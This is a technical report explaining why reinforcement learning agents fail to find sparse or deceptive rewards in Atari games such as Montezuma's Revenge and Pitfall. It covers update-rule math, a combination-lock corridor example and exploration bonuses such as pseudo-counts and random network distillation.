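# Rewards that trained game agents never find, and what this says about reward maximization

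## Reward, exploration and the games in question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal called reward. Video games suit the method because they already keep score. A DeepMind team made the combination famous in 2015 with *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues), which trained a design called the deep Q-network, or DQN, on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. DQN learned from only the screen images and the score, and in 29 of the games it reached more than three quarters of a professional games tester's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs through a labyrinth of rooms collecting keys and treasure, it scored 0, the same as pressing buttons at random. The human record for that game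 was 1,219,200 points in 2019, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019), which compared agents with human record holders.

A program built to raise its score can finish training without scoring any points, partly because of how it learns and partly because of how researchers set up the test.

### How an agent learns from play

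At each step of play, the agent receives an observation (in Atari, the last few screen images), picks an action (a joystick position, with or without the fire button) and gets a new observation and a reward, which in Atari is the change in score. An episode is one playthrough, normally from the starting screen to game over. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. Textbooks write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and in most of the agents discussed here a neural network computes it.

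The return is the total reward collected in one episode. Most training methods discount it, so that each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The choice of γ matters a lot when rewards are far away. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, in *Never Give Up*, used values between 0.99 and 0.997. A reward a thousand steps away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of its undiscounted value when γ is 0.99, and about a twentieth when γ is 0.997. Researchers nevertheless compare agents by their undiscounted scores. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, report that agents generally do better even by that measure when they train on the discounted return.

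Training and the trained policy are different things, and much confusion comes from running them together. During training the network's weights keep changing and the agent makes some of its moves at random. Training ends when a fixed budget runs out, conventionally 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. What remains is the trained policy, a network with fixed weights that turns screen images into moves. DQN's network takes no reward as input at all. Reward had its effect earlier, by way of the weights. (Some later agents, Never Give Up among them, do feed the most recent reward back into the network.)

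Deep Q-learning, the method behind DQN, trains the network to estimate the return from each available action, assuming the agent plays as well as possible afterwards. This estimate is the action's Q-value, Q(s,a). Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The method computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. It then adjusts the weights to move Q(s,a) slightly towards that target. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from rewarded states to the states that lead to them. To keep training stable, Mnih and colleagues had the agent store its experiences and train on random samples of them, and compute its targets with an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally.

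Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The network outputs a probability for every action, and the agent draws its moves from that distribution. After a stretch of play, the method compares the return that followed each move with the return it had predicted from that state. It then makes moves more probable if they turned out better than predicted and less probable if they turned out worse. Each move contributes a multiple of (G − b)∇log π(a|s) to the change in the weights, where G is the return that followed the move and b is the predicted return. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a widely used policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update.

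Under either method the agent also has to try moves other than the one it currently favours. DQN uses ε-greedy exploration, which plays a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise plays the action with the highest Q-value. A policy-gradient agent explores by sampling, so an action with a probability of 3% is still chosen occasionally. Both schemes work well where rewards are frequent. If the states are few enough to list in a table, they will eventually find the best policy, provided exploration never stops. But Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that the number of steps required grows exponentially with the size of the state space, and the Atari console's 1,024 bits of memory allow up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states. The joystick offers 18 actions, so a particular sequence of ten random actions comes up about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The odds of reaching a given place are better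 than this, because many different sequences lead there, but they still fall quickly as the required sequence gets longer.

Sparse or deceptive rewards make this worse. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a household robot that has to get to a coffee machine. If its designers reward it only on arrival, the reward is sparse, because it comes only after a long sequence of correct actions. If they reward it for reducing its straight-line distance to the machine, it gets constant feedback, but the reward may be deceptive. The robot can drive into a dead end near the machine and stay there, because the way round would first take it further away.

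Montezuma's Revenge is the standard sparse game. Its rewards lie hundreds of precise actions apart, according to *Go-Explore*, an earlier paper by the same group (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019). Pitfall, a treasure hunt in a jungle, is both sparse and deceptive. It has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms, and many ordinary actions lose a few points, so agents commonly learn to stand still or move around only near the start. Small gains can also mislead agents. In Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues saw an agent discover that a bonus reappears whenever the level changes and spend the rest of its training collecting that same bonus until time ran out.

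### The Atari suite and its test conditions

Researchers usually test exploration in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that makes about 60 Atari 2600 games available to learning programs. One advantage of these games is that nobody designed them with such programs in mind. Seven are commonly singled out as hard-exploration games with sparse rewards, meaning that random variation around the current behaviour almost never reaches the important rewards: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Venture, Gravitar, Solaris and Freeway. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) notes that these games got the label because DQN with ε-greedy exploration did badly in them, and that stronger learners with the same random exploration have since done better in several.

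Three test conditions change which rewards an agent can find, or has any reason to look for.

The emulated console has no source of randomness, so the same inputs always produce the same game, and a program can score well by memorizing a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude algorithm, the Brute, which replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally varies it. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice DQN's 3,501. They then added sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell to 3,123. Sticky actions have since become the recommended standard. They also make some rewards impossible to reach reliably, in particular those that depend on a perfectly timed series of inputs,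 as some glitches do. Papers differ on whether they apply sticky actions during training or only in the final test, which makes many published scores hard to compare.

Reward clipping changes the reward that agents are trained on. Because scores vary enormously between games, DQN and many of its successors keep only the sign of each reward (−1, 0 or 1), which lets one set of training parameters serve every game. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents trained this way learn to avoid strikes in Bowling. A run of strikes brings one large reward that clipping reduces to 1, whereas knocking the pins over one at a time brings many separate rewards of 1. Agents that seem to be failing to go for points are therefore playing well by the clipped reward.

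Episodes also have time limits. Play stops after 5 minutes in some papers and after 30 in others, and OpenAI's Gym, a popular software package, sets a default limit of 400,000 frames, a little under two hours. Human record holders played for several hours. An agent cannot earn points that lie beyond the cut-off, so it would be unfair to penalize it for missing them.

### What counts as unfound reward

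In this report, an unfound reward is one that is known to be attainable in a game but that an agent never collected during training. A robotics experiment in a 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues is a clear example. A simulated arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for success. PPO trained on this task for a billion frames without receiving a reward, although another method got the arm to do it.

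A low final score does not show that an agent never found a reward, because it may collect a reward and fail to learn from it. When Machado and colleagues retrained DQN on Montezuma's Revenge, it occasionally got points but never learned to get them consistently. So despite the 0 at the top of this section, the agent may well have collected the first few hundred points during training without any lasting effect on its policy, though it surely never found most of the 1.2 million.

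An agent may also learn to get a reward and later lose the ability. In Centipede, Machado and colleagues found that a learner simpler than DQN, with hand-designed visual features, reached a high score early in training and then lost it. DQN's scores also dropped in that game, though less steeply. Forgetting can also keep an agent from finding a reward in the first place. Ecoffet and colleagues argued in 2019 that an agent that explores one region and then drifts to another may forget how to return to the edge of the first, and so never find a reward just past that edge.

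Telling these cases apart requires a record of every training episode, which papers seldom publish. An average over the last hundred episodes, the measure that Machado and colleagues recommend, would not show one lucky episode in the middle of training. When a paper reports only such averages, readers have to infer that the agent never found a reward. That inference is strong for rewards deep inside a game but weak for rewards near the start.

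"Attainable" also has to be defined against a standard, and the three in use differ by orders of magnitude. In the table below, the figures for random play, average humans and human records come from Toromanoff and colleagues, who looked up the records in July 2019.

| Yardstick | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Random play, for comparison | 0 | −265 |
| Average human score | 4,753 | 6,464 |
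| Human record | 1,219,200 | 114,000 |
| Highest known trajectory | over 40 million, without a time limit | 114,000 (the human record) |

Most papers score agents on a scale where random play is 0% and the average human score is 100%. By this measure, DeepMind (2020) announced that its program Agent57 had passed the human baseline even in the hardest games of a 57-game set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputes that such results amount to superhuman play and proposes human world records as the standard instead. The objection seems right, at least for the present purpose, because an agent that scores 5,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge beats the average human but has less than half a percent of the record. Toromanoff and colleagues, who had proposed the same change two years earlier, found that in the median game their best agent covered about 3% of the distance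 from random play to the record.

The third yardstick is the best run any human or machine is known to have played. For Montezuma's Revenge, that run comes from 2020 experiments in which Ecoffet and colleagues removed the time limit. One agent repeatedly passed 40 million points after the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

Each of these figures is only a lower bound on the optimum, because a higher score may be possible. In Pitfall the bound is tight, because the number of treasures is finite. Ecoffet and colleagues put the maximum at 112,000 points, and the record's extra 2,000 are presumably the points already on the counter when the game starts. Montezuma's Revenge has no known maximum, so any figure for the reward an agent missed there is a minimum.

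## Why reward that is never collected does not enter the updates

Policy-gradient methods and deep Q-learning use reward differently, but the update rules of both include only reward that the agent has collected in play.

### Where the reward enters

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, does without the predicted return b. After each episode it moves the weights in the direction

ĝ = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ

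where Gₜ is the return from step t to the end of the episode. The first factor depends only on the policy. It is the change in the weights that would make the action just taken more likely. The game's reward comes in through Gₜ and nowhere else, so if an episode pays nothing, the whole sum is zero and the weights stay where they are. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, make this observation about agents that bid in simulated auctions, where a bidder that loses every round earns exactly nothing.

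In methods that subtract b from Gₜ, an episode without reward still moves the weights. Suppose b is 0.2 because some earlier episodes earned reward. Every action in an episode without reward then gets a multiplier of −0.2 and becomes a little less likely. The update reflects that the episode went worse than predicted, but not what would have gone better. Averaged over many episodes, the subtracted term cancels out, and after a long stretch without reward, b settles near zero. The prediction can also do harm. Near one collapse, Kumar and colleagues found errors in the predicted returns large enough to reverse the ranking of winning and losing bids.

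Written out in full, the Q-learning update is

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

where α is the learning rate. The game's reward comes in only through r, and the Q-values on the right are the agent's own estimates. If all the estimates start at zero and no step pays, each update replaces a zero with a zero, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) builds a hard case for the method on exactly this fact. A neural network starts from small random estimates instead, so its updates are not zero, but they only bring that initial noise into line with a game that has paid nothing so far. DQN's store of past experience does not help either, since it cannot replay a reward that never came.

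If we train the same agent on two copies of a game that differ only in the size of one reward, using the same random numbers, the two networks will have identical weights until some episode collects that reward. Until then, the agent receives the same images and scores in both copies, so it makes the same moves and updates. An episode that misses the reward therefore carries no information about its size, or even about whether it is a reward or a penalty. Such an episode does carry a little information about where the reward is not, but neither update rule records which places the agent has already searched. The argument applies to any training method that receives only observations and scores, including methods that perturb the network's weights instead of its actions.

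### A corridor with thirty choices

For example, an agent might have to move down a corridor with 30 positions to reach a prize at the end. At each position it has two buttons. One moves it a step forward and the other leaves it where it is, and which button does which varies by position. The episode ends after 30 presses, so a single wrong press means the agent misses the prize.

An agent that presses at random gets all 30 presses right with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about once in 1.07 billion episodes. In a million episodes, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding the prize. The conventional Atari budget of 200 million frames, at one press per frame, would allow about 6.7 million episodes and raise the chance to about 0.6%. In all other runs, the agent finishes training without receiving any reward.

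Raising the prize from 1 to 1,000,000 also raises the average return of random play a millionfold, from 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 9.3 × 10⁻⁴. But it changes nothing in the 999 runs out of 1,000 that miss the prize over a million episodes, for the same reason as in the two copies of the game described above. The larger prize affects only the one run that would also have found the smaller one.

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, analyse the same kind of corridor for methods that train language-model agents. These methods sample a group of K attempts at one task and score each attempt by how far its reward departs from the group's average. If every attempt fails, the average and all the departures are zero, so the training signal is exactly zero. If the chance of a correct step is ε and the corridor has length H,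 an agent with a fixed policy needs at least ε⁻ᴴ/K groups on average before its first success. For 30 steps, two equally likely actions and groups of eight, that is about 134 million groups. In the paper's own training runs, most groups failed entirely in the early stages because the model put most of its probability on actions that changed little in its surroundings, and the failed groups provided no signal to shift it towards other actions.

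### The exact gradient and the sampled gradient

Several theorems prove that policy-gradient methods reach the best policy. They appear to conflict with all this only because "the gradient" is used to mean two different things.

The exact gradient is the derivative of the expected return, which averages over every trajectory the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The successful walk down the corridor has a tiny probability but not a zero one, so it is part of the average. Let pᵢ be the probability of pressing the correct button at position i, set by its own parameter θᵢ through a logistic function. With a prize of R, the expected return V is R·p₁p₂…p₃₀, and

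∂V/∂θᵢ = R · p₁p₂…p₃₀ · (1 − pᵢ)

When every pᵢ is one half, this comes to 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a prize of 1 and 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ for a prize of a million. It is positive at every position, so the exact gradient points down the corridor from the first update, and it grows with the prize.

Training has no access to the exact gradient, so it estimates it from the episodes the agent has played. A single episode gives an estimate of R/2 at every position with probability 2⁻³⁰, and exactly zero otherwise. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its mean equals the exact gradient. But a nonzero estimate occurs only about once in a billion episodes, so a run of a million episodes will almost certainly produce only zeros.

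The theorems mostly concern exact gradients, and they also rely on assumptions that remove the difficulty of reaching the reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient ascent converges to the best policy when the policy has a separate adjustable probability for each action in each state. The proof requires that episodes have some chance of starting in every state. In the corridor, some episodes would then begin at the last position, where the agent can win the prize on a single coin toss. The paper leaves open whether the result holds without this condition. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, under a similar assumption that it calls "sufficient exploration".

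When every episode starts in the same place, even the exact gradient is of little use. Agarwal and colleagues study a chain with four actions per state and show that, for a wide range of poor policies, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. Many of the higher derivatives shrink too, so using curvature information does not solve the problem. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is small would stop at its starting policy. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) has a more general version of the result, in which the gradient tends to zero as rewards become sparser. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task with only three actions on which exact gradient ascent takes exponentially long even from a favourable starting point.

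Sampling can keep an agent from learning to choose the best reward even when a single action would collect it. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares three methods on a single choice between several actions with fixed, positive rewards. With exact gradients, all three converge to the best action. Plain policy gradient converges at the slow 1/t rate, while natural policy gradient, which Mei and colleagues describe as the prototype for PPO, converges exponentially fast. With sampled gradients, the plain method still converges to the best action in the limit, but natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling permanently on a worse one. It raises the probability of whatever action it samples so quickly that it may never sample the best action enough to recover, which Mei and colleagues call a "vicious circle"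 between sampling and updating. They also prove that no method can beat the 1/t rate without this risk unless it has outside information about which action is best.

The plain method's guarantee describes what happens as the number of updates goes to infinity, so it is compatible with a success rate of 0.1%. In the corridor, even a billion episodes is too few to get close to that limit.

### Small rewards and small costs

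An empty corridor is a mild case because the policy stays random and keeps its one-in-a-billion chance of finding the reward. If there are other rewards, training on them can eliminate even that chance.

Suppose the wrong button at the first position opens an exit that pays 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent pressing at random takes this exit in half of its episodes and soon learns to prefer it. Once the probability of going forward at the first position has dropped to 1%, the chance of reaching the prize in an episode is 0.01 × 2⁻²⁹, or about 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹, fifty times lower than before training. The exact gradient depends on the size of the prize. With a prize of a million, going forward is worth only 0.0019 on average to an agent that presses at random afterwards, so even the exact gradient favours the exit. With a prize of a billion, going forward is worth 1.9 and the exact gradient favours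 it, but the sampled gradient still leads to the exit in nearly every run.

A small reward on the right path has the opposite effect. If the 0.1 reward were ten steps down the corridor, random play would find it about once in a thousand episodes. An agent that had learned to make those ten steps reliably would have only 20 choices left to guess, and would have about a 60% chance of finding the prize in another million episodes. Whether intermediate rewards help or hurt therefore depends on where they are. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) includes an "antishaped" test task with extra rewards designed to lead the search away from the best sequence.

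Penalties along the way can keep an agent from finding a reward, just as a tempting exit can. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a diver who moves down a grid of N by N cells and can reach a chest in the far corner only by moving right at every step. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, for a total of 0.01. The chest holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal odds. An agent that simply maximizes its current estimate of the return never goes to the chest, because the chest is worth nothing on average and the steps towards it are penalized.

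The same thing happens in the corridor if each step forward carries a penalty of 0.001. In nearly every run, the agent only gets evidence that moving forward lowers the return. If learning reduces the probability of a correct press from 0.5 to 0.4 at every step, the chance of reaching the prize falls by a factor of about 800. Further training pushes the agent towards standing still, much as the penalties in Pitfall do.

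A neural network adds another complication because all positions share its weights. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) examined a minimal case with two situations, each with its own correct action, and a policy with one shared parameter. Improving in one situation often made the policy worse in the other. The agent then produced few rewarded examples of the neglected situation, and learning there nearly stopped for a long time. The stall disappeared when the training data came from a uniformly random policy, which suggests that the agent's control over its own training data was part of the cause. In the corridor, learning to take the exit could likewise disturb what the network does at positions the agent rarely visits.

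An agent can even lose a reward that it was already collecting. Kumar and colleagues started their bidders well above the winning price, so they won from the start. At one learning rate, all three runs of a method with learned value predictions improved substantially, then slipped below the winning price and stayed near zero for the rest of training. Winning bids were still possible, but too rare to pull the policy back. Three runs in one simulated auction are weak evidence of how often this happens, though the mechanism follows directly from the update rule.

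### Discounting, clipping and shrinking randomness

Discounting changes how much the prize is worth once the agent has found it, but not the chance of finding it by random play. At γ = 0.99, a prize of 1 that is more than 229 steps away is worth less than an immediate reward of 0.1. At γ = 0.997, the threshold is 766 steps. An agent that has already found a distant prize and still takes the nearby exit may be following its training objective correctly.

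Reward clipping distorts the corridor more severely. It turns both the prize of a million and the exit's 0.1 into 1. The exit's reward comes sooner, so a discounting agent should prefer it. Clipping also turns the penalty of 0.001 per step into a penalty of 1. A successful walk now scores about −28, and the best policy under the clipped reward is to stand still, however well the agent explores.

Most training schemes also reduce randomness over time. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues warn that a strategy that becomes greedy after a finite number of steps may never gather the data it needs. Under ε-greedy exploration with ε at 0.1, an agent that prefers the wrong button at every position presses the correct one only 5% of the time, so its chance of walking the whole corridor is about 10⁻³⁹. The chance is 21% for an agent that prefers the correct button at every position.

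Policy gradients have a related weakness when the policy turns adjustable scores into probabilities. The exact gradient for an action is then proportional to the action's probability, so even the best action gets very small corrections if its probability is near zero. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives this as the intuition for why convergence can become unreasonably slow. A common remedy is to add a bonus for keeping the policy random. This prevents the policy from settling on an action too early, but even the most random policy, which presses both buttons equally often, still has a one in a billion chance of reaching the reward in the corridor.

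### How the cost grows with length

Theorists call the corridor a combination lock, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* traces it to at least a 1993 paper by Koenig and Simmons. Each added choice between two actions doubles the expected length of the search, so 20 choices take about a million episodes, 30 take a billion and 50 take 1.1 quadrillion. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrast this with single-choice problems, where ε-greedy exploration is somewhat inefficient but workable. On the lock, its performance is "disastrous rather than merely suboptimal", because with H choices the agent needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes before it does any better than failing.

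These results are about particular ways of exploring, and the lock itself is easy to solve. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms that explore systematically can solve such chains, and the number of samples they need grows only polynomially with the chain's length. In the corridor, an agent could note which button moved it forward at each position, walk to the furthest position it knows and try a button there. It would reach the prize by its sixth episode. For the diver's grid, *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* gives a similar strategy that needs 25.5 episodes on average when N is 50.

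Under all such strategies, the agent values a step for the places it leads to. The diver paper calls this deep exploration and shows that curiosity about the next step alone is not enough. An agent that accepts the penalty for moving right only when it expects to learn something immediately will stop moving right once it knows what the buttons in the first cell do.

Few games are as strict as a combination lock, since a player can often undo an early mistake. The exponential figures describe a worst case, and how close a given game comes to it has to be tested by experiment.

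### Reaching a reward without having learned from it

A trained agent may still reach a reward it did not collect in training. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) notes that in a large game the agent visits only a small part of the possible states while it trains. It has to act in the others by generalizing, which a network does automatically because states that look alike produce similar outputs.

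Suppose a lamp lights up next to the correct button at each position, and a few coins lie along the first ten. The coins teach the agent to press the lit button. It may well keep doing so for the remaining 20 positions and reach a prize that has had no influence on its weights. If the designers had put a bomb there instead, the same network would have walked into it. The same effect is possible in the group-based training of language-model agents. Yang and colleagues note that updates from other groups can still improve the policy while one group fails completely, so success on easy tasks can carry over to a hard one.

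The agent can learn from the prize if the lucky walk happens during training, because the prize then enters the next update. Once training has ended, finding the prize does not change the weights.

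## What agents found and missed in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall resemble the corridor with thirty choices, but are less strict. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a sequence of dozens of well-timed moves before the score changes. In Pitfall, the score starts changing early, but it can only go down until the player has travelled a long way.

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

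The player controls an explorer called Panama Joe, who starts near the top of a room with a key in it. Taking the key earns the first points of the game. In Sasikumar's account of the route, Joe has to:

1. climb down a ladder
2. jump onto a hanging rope
3. jump from the rope onto a raised platform
4. climb down a second ladder
5. walk left and jump over a patrolling skull
6. climb a third ladder and take the key.

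Joe loses a life if he falls or touches the skull, and nothing before the key earns any points.

Agents usually pick one of the 18 actions every four frames. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) estimates that the route to the key takes about 70 such decisions. Random play would produce one exact sequence of that length about once in 10⁸⁸ attempts, but many other sequences also lead to the key. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent takes the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

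That is rare, but the conventional training run of 200 million frames contains 50 million decisions, enough for purely random play to take the key a hundred times or more and to leave the room perhaps ten or twenty times. So agents seldom fail to find the key. Burda and colleagues make the same point when they call the early failures in this room "not necessarily a failure of exploration".

But agents do not stay random for long. In the experiments of Ali Taïga and colleagues, the share of random moves falls from 100% to 1% over the first million frames, or 250,000 decisions. Random play takes the key about once in that many decisions. From then on the agent mostly follows its own estimates, and one or two lucky episodes provide little data for them.

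Most agents are allowed to use all five of Joe's lives, and losing one can help them get past the skull. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) points out that the skull disappears after one collision. Joe then reappears where he entered the room, as Ecoffet and colleagues note, so a player with a life to spare can run into the skull and walk the route again without it. The agents in the 2020 experiment had only one life. Even with demonstrations to learn from, they needed about 25 million actions before they got out of the room in 90% of attempts.

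Human players can rule out many actions because they recognize the objects on the screen. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) gives the example of a beginner who sees Joe on a ladder and tries only up and down. An untrained network doesn't recognize the ladder, so it has to try all 18 actions there, and again on the rope and on the platform.

### Four keys and six doors

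Once Joe has the key, he can go back up and open one of two doors. The other 23 rooms of the first level are behind them, laid out as a pyramid. Some are dark unless he finds a torch.

The level contains four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, and opening a door earns points immediately but uses up the key. The level ends in a room behind two locked doors, so a player who wants to finish it has to leave some other doors locked, despite the points for opening them, and save two keys for the end. By Lintunen and Machado's count, finishing the level requires at least three of the keys and visits to at least 15 of the 24 rooms.

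The rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are therefore deceptive as well as sparse. An agent that has learned that opening doors earns reward will spend its keys on the nearest doors, and all the rewards it has collected so far support doing so.

### Why standing still pays in Pitfall

Pitfall gives the player 20 minutes to collect treasure in a jungle. The treasures are far from the start, and the player must get past holes, deadly puddles and rolling barrels to reach them. A player who touches a barrel loses points. In the Never Give Up experiments of Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, a learning agent finally reached a treasure without outside help, after crossing 14 rooms with no positive reward.

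An agent that starts by moving at random hits these penalties within seconds and loses more than 200 points per episode on average. As in the corridor with a penalty on every forward step, training makes the penalized moves rarer. Standing still incurs almost no penalties, so it returns about 0, which is the best result the agent has experienced if no episode has included a treasure. As the agent learns to move less, its chance of crossing 14 rooms shrinks.

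Reward clipping adds to the difficulty. The 32 treasures are worth 3,500 points each on average, but after clipping each counts as 1, and each collision with a barrel counts as −1. Even an agent that had found a treasure would get more reward by leaving it alone if reaching it involved two collisions.

This happens quickly. Ali Taïga and colleagues trained Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with several later improvements, using ordinary ε-greedy exploration. After 10 million frames, a twentieth of its training, it averaged −13 points in Pitfall and had eliminated nearly all the losses of random play. After 200 million frames it averaged −5, and the additional training had brought it no treasure.

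### Scores without an exploration bonus

In Montezuma's Revenge, the same Rainbow agent averaged 780 points across five runs, both after 100 million frames and after 200 million. The experiment used sticky actions in training and testing.

Other agents without an exploration bonus do better, but they all stop at nearly the same score. Rainbow with noisy networks, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights instead of choosing random moves, reached 2,435 points after 200 million frames. Burda and colleagues trained PPO for about 2 billion frames with sticky actions and got 2,497. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran R2D2, a successor to DQN that has a memory and plays hundreds of copies of the game in parallel, for 35 billion frames, or more than 18 years of continuous play. It reached about 2,300.

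These agents differ in more than training time, so the comparison is rough, but 175 times as much play made no visible difference. If the agents had kept finding rewards and had only been slow to learn from them, more training should have helped.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) provides more direct evidence. It describes an experiment that logged Joe's room at every step of training by reading the console's memory, a kind of complete record that papers seldom contain. In 50 million frames, a DQN agent without a bonus saw two rooms, so it found none of the rewards in the other 22.

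In Pitfall, PPO scored 0 and R2D2 scored −3.5. Burda and colleagues report that their PPO agent found no positive reward in the game, and they call this result typical.

### Bonuses from estimated counts

An exploration bonus changes the reward that the agent trains on. At every step the training method computes

r = r_game + β · r_bonus

where r_bonus is large in unfamiliar states and β sets its weight. Researchers still score the agent by the game's points alone.

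In a game with few states, the method could count the visits N(s) to each state and give the agent a bonus of 1/√N(s). Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so with a simple count nearly every image would be new. The 2016 experiment therefore estimated the count with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each image based on how well it matches the images seen so far.

Suppose the model gives an image the probability ρ, and after one more round of training on that image it gives ρ′. If the model were simply counting, an image seen N times among n would have ρ = N/n, and one more sighting would make it ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

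N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

This is the pseudo-count. It is larger for images the model already knows well, because another look changes their probability little. If one more look raises an image's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the pseudo-count is about 1 and so is the bonus. If it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.0501, the pseudo-count is about 475 and the bonus is about 0.046.

The agent receives the bonus as soon as it reaches a new place, unlike a distant treasure, so the bonus enters the updates. Value spreads back from the new place to the steps that led there, and the agent returns and gets a little further. The bonus for a place fades as the place becomes familiar, while the places beyond it still give one. The bonus serves the same purpose as the small rewards on the right path in the corridor.

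After 50 million frames, the DQN agent with this bonus had seen 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and averaged 2,461 points. At 100 million frames it averaged 3,439, and its best return was 6,600. Sasikumar instead estimated familiarity from image features and got an agent to 14 rooms. These experiments predate the recommendation to use sticky actions.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues found a way to measure novelty without a density model. Their method, random network distillation or RND, uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second trains on the images that the agent sees and tries to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the second network's squared error:

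r_bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Here f is the fixed network and f̂ is the one in training. Networks make smaller errors on images like those they have trained on, so the error is small in familiar rooms and large in new ones. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the error on a digit fell only as the number of training examples of that digit grew. The network in training did not learn to copy the fixed one perfectly, which is possible in principle and would remove the error even in places the agent has never seen.

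The agent predicts the output of a fixed random network instead of the next screen because some of the next screen is unpredictable however much the agent has seen. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will seek out those unpredictable parts, so it would watch a television showing static forever. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this when they built a bonus from errors in predicting the next screen's features. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 400 points and ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made it impossible to tell whether the next step would take Joe across the boundary. Predicting the fixed network's output avoids this source of error, because the network always gives the same output for the same image.

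The agent also estimated the future bonus and the future game score separately. The bonus estimate included bonuses from later episodes, because otherwise the agent would treat a game over as the loss of everything still to discover and would avoid risky jumps. The score estimate stopped at game over, because otherwise the agent could do well by taking an early reward, dying on purpose and repeating.

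In one set of experiments, the agents trained on the bonus alone, without the game's points. They still found more than half the rooms. One run found 21, and the best return was 6,700 points. The agents picked up keys and opened doors because doing so led to new screens. Once the objects became familiar, the agents no longer took them consistently.

Trained on both kinds of reward for about 2 billion frames with sticky actions, RND averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the average human's 4,753. Burda and colleagues report that their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In one run with another configuration, the agent visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once, scoring 17,500 in that episode.

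The agents rarely passed the level because doing so required saving keys. Opening a door gave an immediate reward, and the extra novelty from saving the key was too small to outweigh it, so they stumbled on the right order only occasionally. They also developed a habit Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a skull or moving in between laser gates, presumably because such close calls were rare in its experience and still earned a novelty bonus.

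In Pitfall, RND scored −3 and found no positive reward. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues later suggested three possible reasons why a novelty bonus like RND's helps little there. Many of the jungle rooms look alike, so the agent earns little bonus for entering a new one. The countdown timer on the screen makes old rooms look new. Finally, every room has hazards, so an agent that tends to approach them will not get far.

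### Never Give Up and Agent57

All of these bonuses fade as a place loses its novelty. The agent then has no reason to go back, even if something valuable lies just beyond it. Ecoffet and colleagues give this as part of their explanation for the failures. Never Give Up adds a second measure of novelty that resets in every episode.

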